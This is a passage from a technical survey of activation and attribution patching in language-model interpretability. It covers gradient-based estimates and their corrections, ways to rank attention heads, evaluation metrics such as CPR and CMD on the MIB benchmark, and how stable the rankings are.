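$$\hat{E}_{u \to v} = (o_u^D - o_u^R) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} F$$

Nanda had suggested this extension and tried it on pairs of heads. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) turned it into a method of searching for circuits, called edge attribution patching. They computed a score for every connection, averaged its absolute value over prompt pairs, and kept the highest-scoring connections. On the John and Mary task and the task of completing a war's dates, this method recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. On a third task, completing Python documentation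 in a four-layer model, ACDC with KL divergence did better than edge attribution patching.

The result is surprising because ACDC tests connections with exact patches, which edge attribution patching only approximates. The approximation was poor on the documentation task, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. But a search for a circuit only needs the right connections to score above the cutoff, and ACDC's results also depend on the order of its tests. Syed and colleagues got better results on this task by running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining connections.

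KL divergence from the clean run's output doesn't work as the score when the clean run is the recipient. The divergence is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the method would estimate no effect for any connection. Denoising estimates don't have this problem because their recipient is the corrupted run, which isn't at that minimum.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Another way round the problem is to measure the gradient at several points between the two runs. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a technique from 2017. For a single component, it rests on an exact identity:

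$$F(a^D) - F(a^R) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla F(a^R + t\delta)\, dt$$

Averaging the gradient over enough points gives the exact effect. But moving one component at a time requires separate passes for each component, which removes the main advantage of attribution patching.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoided this cost by blending the inputs. They mixed the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, ran the model on each mixture, and averaged the gradients for every connection:

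$$\hat{E}_{u \to v} = (o_u^D - o_u^R) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} F\big(e^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $e^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th mixture, and five mixtures were enough. All connections share the same passes, so the method needs little compute. However, everything in the model changes at once, so the average is no longer guaranteed to approach the exact effect of patching one connection. The mixtures are also inputs that no text would produce.

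Even so, on several tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits Hanna and colleagues found this way reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those from plain edge attribution patching.

### When an attention weight is saturated

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large exact effects but small estimates, because a later check won't catch these errors. They found two common causes, one of which mainly affects queries and keys.

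Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The second token's scaled attention score is 0, and a patch lowers the first token's score from 6 to −2. The first token's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the head now attends mostly to the second token. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point. The weight $A$ changes by $A(1-A)$, or about 0.0025, per unit of score, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The real fall is 0.88, about 45 times as large.

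The accuracy of the estimate depends on the direction of the patch. If the score starts at −2 and rises to 6, the gradient at the starting point is 0.105, which gives an estimated rise of 0.84 in the attention weight, close to the real rise of 0.88. A query or key that seems unimportant in a noising estimate may therefore seem important in a denoising one.

The remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query patch at position $i$, the program combines the donor's query with the recipient's keys to get new attention weights $A'_{ij}$. The estimate is then

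$$\hat{E} = \sum_j \left(A'_{ij} - A^{R}_{ij}\right) \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

If moving all the weight from the first token to the second would lower the score by 4, the plain estimate for the example is −0.08 and the corrected one is −3.5. Keys take more work to correct because every later position uses them. A simple program would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to the square. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

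In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, the gradient estimate gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects. For most of them, the attention weights changed a lot between the two runs, as expected if saturation caused the errors. The softmax correction removed most of these errors.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

The other cause is cancellation. A component can raise the score directly while lowering it through a later layer, and a small error in estimating either effect may then bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect is −1.8, so its exact total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, it gives −1.998, and the estimated total is 0.002, which is a hundred times too small.

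Kramár and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. This gives the estimate for a model in which the layer doesn't react to the patch. They average the absolute values of the results:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{E}_{\ell}\big|$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{E}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The sum is divided by $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always makes the estimate zero.

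Suppose the neuron's indirect effect passes through one layer of a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.002. The average is 2.02/11, or 0.18, which is so close to the exact effect only by coincidence. In a model with 36 layers, the same neuron would get 0.06. The method can keep a component on the list of candidates, but it doesn't reliably measure the component's effect.

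Among the neurons in Pythia-12B, the procedure greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses. Two of the three that Kramár and colleagues highlight had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the errors. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another source, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. The extra backward passes also require a lot of compute, and they help less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

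### Comparison with other ways to search

Since neither remedy is perfect, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to test with actual patching, starting with the largest estimates. Testing an unimportant component with a high estimate wastes one run, while an important component with a falsely low estimate goes unnoticed until the search reaches it.

Tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters compared methods by the total number of runs needed to find and exactly patch the components with the largest effects, including the runs used to make the estimates. If the correct ranking were known in advance, patching the top $K$ components would take $K$ runs. One set of tests treated each neuron at each token as a component. Another treated each attention head's query, key, value and output at each token as separate components.

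Attribution patching needed fewer runs to find the top components than patching in blocks, hierarchical splitting, subsampling or patching components in random order. The softmax correction improved it further. Blocking layers in turn took noticeable extra compute at the start, so it helped mainly when it found a component that the other estimates had missed. The remaining misses mattered much less when the goal was to find only 90% of the top components, which shows that they were few.

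The advantage didn't depend on closely matched prompts, since attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text. But Kramár and colleagues tested few prompt pairs, because they needed the exact effects for comparison. They also didn't test large components such as whole layers, for which a linear estimate should be worse.

Researchers can also check for components the search may have missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest, as in subsampling. This gives an effect and a margin of error for each remaining component, from which they can calculate a limit that all the remaining effects probably fall below. The check can show whether any components with large effects are likely to remain, but not which ones they are.

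### Adding the second-order term

Two studies from 2026 try to correct the estimates themselves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat{E}_2 = \delta \cdot \nabla F(a^R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Writing out the matrix $H$ would take a lot of compute, but the formula uses only its product with $\delta$. A program can get this product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating the result. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path from $a^R$ to $a^D$ into $K$ equal steps and apply the formula at the start of each. The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

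The saturated attention weight shows what each method can do when its score falls from 6 to −2:

| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.02 |
| Gradient and second-order term at the starting point | −0.10 |
| Average gradient at five points | −0.78 |
| Gradient and second-order term at five points | −0.92 |
| Exact change | −0.88 |

At a flat starting point, even the second derivative contains little information about the steep part of the curve, so the methods have to use points further along the path.

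Zhang and Wang tested attention heads and MLP neurons in five model families. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The score was the log probability of the correct token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
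| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The best result for the larger models is an 82% reduction in error, for Llama-3.1-8B on the John and Mary task. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single second-order step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, the corrections helped little. Going from one step to five barely changed the result for Gemma-2-9B, although it should shrink the bound on the error 25-fold. Much of the remaining error on these tasks may therefore come from something other than the missing terms of the series.

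Errors in the estimates can change a head's rank. The GPT-2 head L4H11, part of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task, ranks 7th by exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th. On the later-year task, the estimates identified an average of 70.1% of the top five heads, and five-step correction raised this to 83.2%.

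Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning sign. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{E}|}$$

A value near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had such large errors. L4H11 had a value of 1.32.

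They conclude that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond, rather than from the curvature at the component itself. For neurons, the correlation between the two kinds of curvature was only 0.04. This need not contradict the saturation that Kramár and colleagues found, because a query or key feeds straight into a softmax, while a head's output enters the residual stream and passes through its first non-linearity later.

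The practical case for the correction is weaker. By Zhang and Wang's count, it takes two backward passes per head for one step and ten for five, plus the forward passes. Patching the same head exactly takes one forward pass, so it needs less compute and has no approximation error. Computing the warning sign also requires the second-order term, so it doesn't avoid this computation. The correction takes much less compute than integrating gradients separately for each head, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size, but exact patching takes even less.

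### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use the extra computation for exact patches. An exact patch shows the error of one estimate, which helps correct other estimates if their errors are similar. In GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt also tended to have the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur across prompts.

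For a single prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Rank the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a few components from each group exactly, and take the median error of this sample.
3. Add the median error to every estimate that has no exact measurement.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

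The median works better than the mean because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 4, the median is −0.2, which is close to most of them, while the mean is 0.64. The sample also has to represent ordinary components. When the researchers instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

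They tested this on the neurons of single MLP layers, with 256 exact patches per layer. The baseline used the same computing time only for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. Across three tasks, the average error was lower than the baseline's by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

The correction makes the estimated sizes of many small effects more accurate, which matters more for adding them up than for ranking them. It does little to help find the most important neurons, since both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma. Adding the same number to the estimates of all unmeasured effects also leaves their order unchanged, at least when the ranking keeps positive and negative effects separate.

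A separate version for many prompts corrects for each component's typical error. The researchers patched some attention heads exactly on calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with only 13–18% of heads measured and no exact patches on the new prompts. Where the correction helped, it was projected to save as much computation as calibration required after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

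On the John and Mary task, however, the same correction raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think the choice of calibration measurements may be responsible. On each prompt, they measured heads with large estimates first, so they measured many heads only on prompts where those heads seemed unusually important, and the errors there may not be typical. For subject–verb agreement, the correction had no clear benefit. Researchers should therefore check a learned correction on separate prompts before relying on it.

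### Finding the top heads and ordering all of them

How well estimated effects match exact ones depends on how the match is measured. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue abstract patterns of words, such as AAABAAA, where the next word is B. The researchers patched each head's average clean output into prompts with scrambled patterns and measured the probability of the correct answer.

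| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (sizes) | .983 |
| Spearman correlation (ranks) | .60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations differ because most heads have such small effects that tiny errors in the estimates can change their order. Suppose three heads have exact effects of 10, 5 and 3, and five others have effects of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the estimates are exactly right for the first three but put the other five in reverse order, the Pearson correlation is almost 1, while the Spearman correlation is only .52. Pinier and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a good way to select the strongest heads, but say that the complete estimated and exact rankings aren't interchangeable. They also warn that a check on one model doesn't establish the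 same accuracy in the 16 others they studied.

The estimates can also put components in roughly the right order while being far off in size. Zhang and Wang found their highest Kendall rank correlation, 0.72, in Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, but the estimates for the top five components had an average error of 52%. In Pythia-410M the rank correlation was as low as 0.35. A single measure of agreement therefore can't establish that the estimates are good for every purpose.

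Agreement can also fail completely. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms or swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of whole layers in the part that generates movements. The score was the error in the predicted movement.

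| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | .946 | .972 |
| π0.5 | .089 | .097 |

For π0.5, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The estimates were usually too small, and for swapped directions they could have the wrong sign. In four layers, attribution patching gave effects of 0.0002 to 0.0013, whereas exact patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. Without the swapped directions, the rank correlation rose to .25, still too low to be useful. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up over the many non-linear steps between an early layer and the output. They patched whole layers, which is a larger change than patching single heads, so their result doesn't show how accurate estimates for π0.5's heads would be. But the estimates for GR00T were accurate with the same kind of patch, so patch size can't be the only reason the estimates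 for π0.5 were poor.

These results support using the gradient to make a short list of the strongest heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching the top 150 candidates exactly takes 150 runs per prompt pair instead of 5,120, and corrects their estimated effect sizes and their order relative to one another. Before relying on the list in a new model, it is worth also patching a random sample of the other heads, because patching only the top candidates can't reveal a head that the estimates missed. The gradient isn't accurate enough to rank every head. Patching every head exactly would remove its errors, but the order of thousands of heads with effects close to zero could still change with a different set of prompts.

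## Turning effect sizes into a ranking and testing it

Patching each of 1,024 heads on 200 prompt pairs produces 204,800 effects. To rank the heads, a researcher has to reduce each head's 200 effects to one number, and the choice of method can change which head ranks first.

### One number per head

These four imaginary heads have different effects, in logits, across a set of prompts:

| Head | Effect on each prompt | Average | Size of the average | Average size |
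|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 on half, −2 on the other half | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +1 on all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1.5 on all | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | +4 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The signed average puts B first and suits a search for heads that support the answer. The absolute value of the average puts C first, because it ignores whether a consistent effect helps or harms. Taking absolute values before averaging puts A first. This finds heads that matter on individual prompts, but it also favours heads whose effects merely vary. If a head's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, however many prompts are used. D has the largest effect of any head on a tenth of the prompts but comes first in none of the rankings, so the effects on a single prompt are a better guide to that decision than these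 averages.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared signed and absolute rankings in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five tasks each. It tested how well the top heads reproduced the behaviour on their own and how much of the behaviour disappeared without them. With exact patching, the signed ranking scored 0.59 on the first test and 0.64 on the second, while the absolute ranking scored 0.50 and 0.56, out of a maximum of 1. Both tests measure support for the right answer, so a ranking that includes heads that strongly reduce that support is bound to do worse.

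Normalisation can also change the ranking. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 10 logits on one prompt and by 0.5 on another. Head A recovers 2 and 0.1 logits, and head B recovers 1 and 0.4. A has the larger average in logits, 1.05 against 0.7. As a share of each prompt's gap, A recovers 20% both times while B recovers 10% and 80%, so B ranks first with an average of 45%. Dividing the average recovery by the average gap ranks A first again, by 20% to 13%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average before dividing, which keeps prompts with tiny gaps from dominating the result.

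The list also needs a cut-off. Some researchers keep a fixed number of heads, and others keep the smallest group that reaches a target. Zhang and Nanda kept every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. This cut-off depends heavily on the strongest head's effect. If one of 144 heads has an effect of 10, five have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, the cut-off is about 1.8 and only the strongest head passes. If the strongest head also had no effect, the cut-off would be about 0.4 and the other five would pass.

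### Why the top estimate is usually too high

A head can rank near the top partly by luck, because its average effect is estimated from a limited sample of prompts. Suppose 1,000 heads have no average effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.32 logits, and about 50 heads will have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. To keep the chance of any false positives below 5%, the researcher would have to ignore every estimate within about 4.1 standard errors of zero.

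The estimates for heads with real effects are also too high on average if those heads were selected for being large. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true effect of a head with estimate $x$ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, x$$

When the two spreads are equal, a head with an estimate of 0.4 should average only 0.2 on new prompts. The formula corrects too much for the few very large effects that real sweeps often contain, but it is a reasonable warning that estimates for the many heads in the middle of the ranking may be exaggerated.

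The remedy is to measure the chosen heads again on prompts that were not used to choose them. Dahiya and Blondin did this when studying the heads that favour the repeated name early in training. They selected heads on one set of prompts and ranked them on a second. Then, without changing the list, they measured the heads' joint effect on prompts with new names and new sentence templates. The logit difference improved by 0.18 to 0.80 in all four models they tested.

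To get confidence intervals, Dahiya and Blondin resampled the templates first and then the prompts within each template. Prompts from the same template resemble one another, so 1,000 prompts from five templates provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts would. All four intervals for the logit difference were above zero. With a stricter score, which also compared the correct name with a third, unrelated name, only two of the four intervals were above zero.

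Resampling can also show how stable a head's rank is. The researcher redraws the prompts with replacement, ranks the heads again, and counts how often each head makes the top ten. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that used resampling to remove connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The team also combined signed and absolute rankings, filling a fixed share of the places with the most positive connections and the rest by absolute size.

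### Random heads as a control

Testing on new prompts corrects the estimated size of an effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than others, because removing any large group of heads damages a model. Pinier and colleagues set the outputs of heads in Llama-3.1-70B to zero while it completed word patterns, a task on which it normally scored 71.5%. Removing 800 of its 5,120 heads at random typically lowered accuracy below 50%. Removing only the 125 heads with the largest patching effects lowered it below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

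A random set should contain the same number of heads as the chosen set and, ideally, the same number from each layer. Otherwise a ranking can look good because it favours layers where removing almost any head is harmful.

Even a comparison with random components matched by size and layer can make a circuit seem more specific than it is. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers to write the next step of short logic proofs. For proofs that combine several rules, they kept only the circuits for those individual rules, and the model still made 93% of its target predictions. It made 30% with matched random components and 77% with circuits for the wrong rules. Most of the advantage over random components therefore came from parts that many proofs share, such as those that handle the format.

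Dura and colleagues moved a model's output towards its behaviour with written-out reasoning by copying the activations of selected heads. Their controls put other activations in the same heads, to test what the heads carry rather than the choice of heads. Random activations did not shift the output in this way. Activations from a different maths problem had a weaker but noticeable effect, so part of what these heads carry is not specific to the problem.

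### Keeping the top heads or removing them

There are two direct tests of a ranked list. One keeps the top $k$ components and gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. The other replaces only the top $k$. Let $m$ be the average logit difference when only the components in brackets run normally:

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{m(\text{top } k) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

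$$\text{removal effect}(k) = \frac{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{all except top } k)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

The two can disagree completely for redundant heads, or for heads that work only together, just as denoising and noising can.

Two recent methods optimise a ranking directly for one of these tests. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, which trains a score for each component. Each training step picks a random $k$, lets roughly the top $k$ components run normally, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, instead patches sets of heads that are likely to matter and adjusts the scores to increase the damage. It starts with large sets and moves to smaller ones, which gives heads that matter only in combination a chance to rise in the ranking.

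Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model had the larger removal effect in 12, while MAttr was more faithful in eight. The average scores also show how strong the ordinary method is:

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Removal effect | Removal effect minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
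| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| The same with integrated gradients, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Accounting for interactions therefore improved the average by at most 0.01 over patching one head at a time. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on larger models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, however, JuntaLearner was slower than exact patching.

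The last column shows which rankings pick out generally important heads rather than task-specific ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the integrated-gradients ranking matched the best methods on removal in four of five tasks. In three tasks, however, removing its top heads damaged the other tasks more than the one under study. Its lists for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. The Jaccard index is the number of heads two lists share divided by the number of distinct heads across both.

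### Scoring the whole curve

A result at a single $k$ depends on the cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections, and calculate two areas:

- *Circuit performance ratio (CPR):* the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and components that support the answer raise it.
- *Circuit–model distance (CMD):* the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

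The sign of a ranking affects both. In a small example, ten heads each add 1 to the logit difference and one subtracts 4, so the full model's logit difference is 6.

| Heads kept | Faithfulness, signed order | Faithfulness, absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.88 |

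The signed order overshoots the full model because it adds the opposing head last, yet it scores better than the absolute order on both measures. The absolute order correctly puts the strongest head first, but this worsens its CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD for this, since Mueller and colleagues intended the measure to reward strong effects in either direction.

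Arora and colleagues object to CPR on two grounds. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at one size can make up for failure at another. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because half of it lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just from faithfulness rising to 1 in that interval.

Plotting circuit size on a logarithmic scale gives small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cap faithfulness at 1, and show that the resulting measure can change which ranking scores better. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. With a second ranking, faithfulness stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the components, then rose above 1. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a marginally better CMD (0.05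 against 0.06), but the first scored higher on the capped logarithmic measure (0.76 against 0.59).

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built these measures into the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods on the same data. Its circuit track uses the John and Mary task, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a harder set of school science questions. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but doesn't test every model on every task.

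Each prompt has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations. Researchers find circuits on training prompts and tune their methods on validation prompts. A public test set allows quick checks, and a private one determines the leaderboard. For the John and Mary task, the private set contains names and objects that the public data lacks. The colour questions have only 50 prompts in each test set, so small score differences on them mean little.

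These are some of the original CMD results:

| Ranking method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

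Rankings of whole heads and MLPs do poorly partly because the benchmark counts keeping a head as keeping all its outgoing connections, so a list of heads reaches the size limit sooner.

The poor result for exact patching in Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best gradient method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, but exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and because the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together.

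In the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores from four methods. On the John and Mary task, this raised the CPR from 1.85 with integrated gradients to 2.43 in GPT-2, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. The team that removed connections with unstable signs had some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than integrated gradients on the colour questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Zhang and Wang later found that their multi-step second-order correction improved both CPR and CMD over the two standard gradient methods in five of six settings.

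MAttr took first place on the leaderboard in 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 1 corresponds to the full model's preference for the right answer, so MAttr's circuits have a much stronger preference than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that push against that answer. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's released circuits of whole components on the public test set, the average CMD was about 0.92, worse than the score of around 0.7 for Mueller and colleagues' random orders. JuntaLearner's average was about 0.24. MAttr's faithfulness did rise earlier as circuits grew, so it is a good way to find small sets of helpful components, but its leaderboard score doesn't mean that it gives the best account of the whole model.

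### How stable the rankings are

Overlap between two lists means little without a baseline. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap score was 0.78–0.80, which corresponds to nearly nine shared groups out of ten. But in a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, choosing randomly from the same candidates gave 0.75–0.77, because there were few candidates. In the model without the zeroed weights, the random baseline was about 0.6, so the agreement there was more informative.

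Ties can also make two rankings agree. Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by how many of a circuit's connections pass through them, and compared the top ten in the two models. The overlap was 0.67, or about eight shared heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by head number. When it broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03.

These connection counts only partly matched the heads' causal effects. For each of nine tasks, Sheng and Fu checked whether the ten heads with the highest counts were among the 100 heads, out of 1,024, with the largest effects when ablated or patched. Depending on the model and intervention, 31 to 46 of the 90 choices met this test, compared with about nine expected by chance. The counts give some information about causal effects, but about half to two-thirds of the choices missed this generous cut-off. The chance figure is probably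 too low, because the chosen heads were concentrated in a few layers and the baseline drew from all of them.

Methods that aim to measure causal effects agree better, though how well depends on the task. On word patterns in Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching and exact patching shared nearly all of their top 20 heads. Zhang and Wang found that on GPT-2's completion of a war's dates, agreement fell from 70% for the top five heads to 52% for the top ten and 49% for the top 20. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two gradient methods each selected 200 connections in models that grade other models' answers. The overlap was 0.42 for connections and 0.54 for the components they join, far above 0.06, which random selection would rarely exceed. Arora and colleagues found that the gradient methods that did poorly on MIB ranked attention heads much as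 MAttr did, and differed from it mainly in how they ranked MLPs.

Rankings based on something other than causal effects can select quite different heads. Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads of 17 models by patching effect, by how consistently they represent the abstract pattern across languages and formats, and by how closely their activity resembles human brain recordings. They removed heads in each order and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random heads:

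| Ranking | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |

A head's similarity to brain activity had almost no correlation with its patching effect in any model. Removing heads that attend to the odd one out in a pattern did less damage on average than removing random heads, although many of the heads with the most brain-like activity attend this way.

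A published circuit is not a perfect reference either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had called a "previous token" head. In 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. This casts doubt on the head's label rather than its place in the circuit. Still, a new method that disagrees with a published account is not necessarily wrong.

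A head with a wide lead is therefore the most likely to keep its place when the prompts, score or method change. On the John and Mary task, only four heads passed Zhang and Nanda's cut-off under every combination of corruption and score. The finding that the top heads by patching effect matter more than random ones is more reliable still, since it held in all 17 of Pinier and colleagues' models. The exact order of lower-ranked heads, the number of "important" heads and which heads near the cut-off make the list are much less reliable.

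Broader descriptions can also hold when individual heads change. Sheng and Fu cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that algorithms and types of component can persist across training and model size even as the specific heads change. In Sheng and Fu's own experiments, repeated extractions always agreed on which of three training conditions produced the larger circuits, but they caution that this doesn't establish that the extractions found the same components.

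## What a large patching effect does and does not show

A head can rank first on every set of prompts and still not be the reason for the model's decision. A patch establishes something narrower: on this prompt, with everything else fixed, replacing this activation changed the score by this much. To conclude that the head is responsible for the decision, and that anyone who wants a different decision should edit it, a researcher needs five premises:

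1. The patched state is one the model could be in.
2. The two prompts differ only in what the experiment is about.
3. The head computes the information instead of passing on what earlier components computed.
4. The head does the same job on other text.
5. The place where patching has the largest effect is the best place to change the model.

### States that no prompt produces

A patch combines activations from two prompts. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, one head's output comes from a sentence about Paris while most of the residual stream comes from a sentence about Rome, and perhaps no text would produce that combination. A pattern patch mixes the prompts even within one head, because attention weights computed on one prompt multiply values from the other.

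Such mixtures can have effects that neither prompt would produce. Suppose two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1 on one kind of prompt and both −1 on the other, and a later neuron outputs $\max(0,\, a_1 - a_2 - 1)$. The two activations are equal on both kinds of prompt, so the neuron outputs 0. If a patch changes only $a_1$ from −1 to 1, the neuron outputs 1. The patch may then change the answer through a neuron that plays no part in either original answer.

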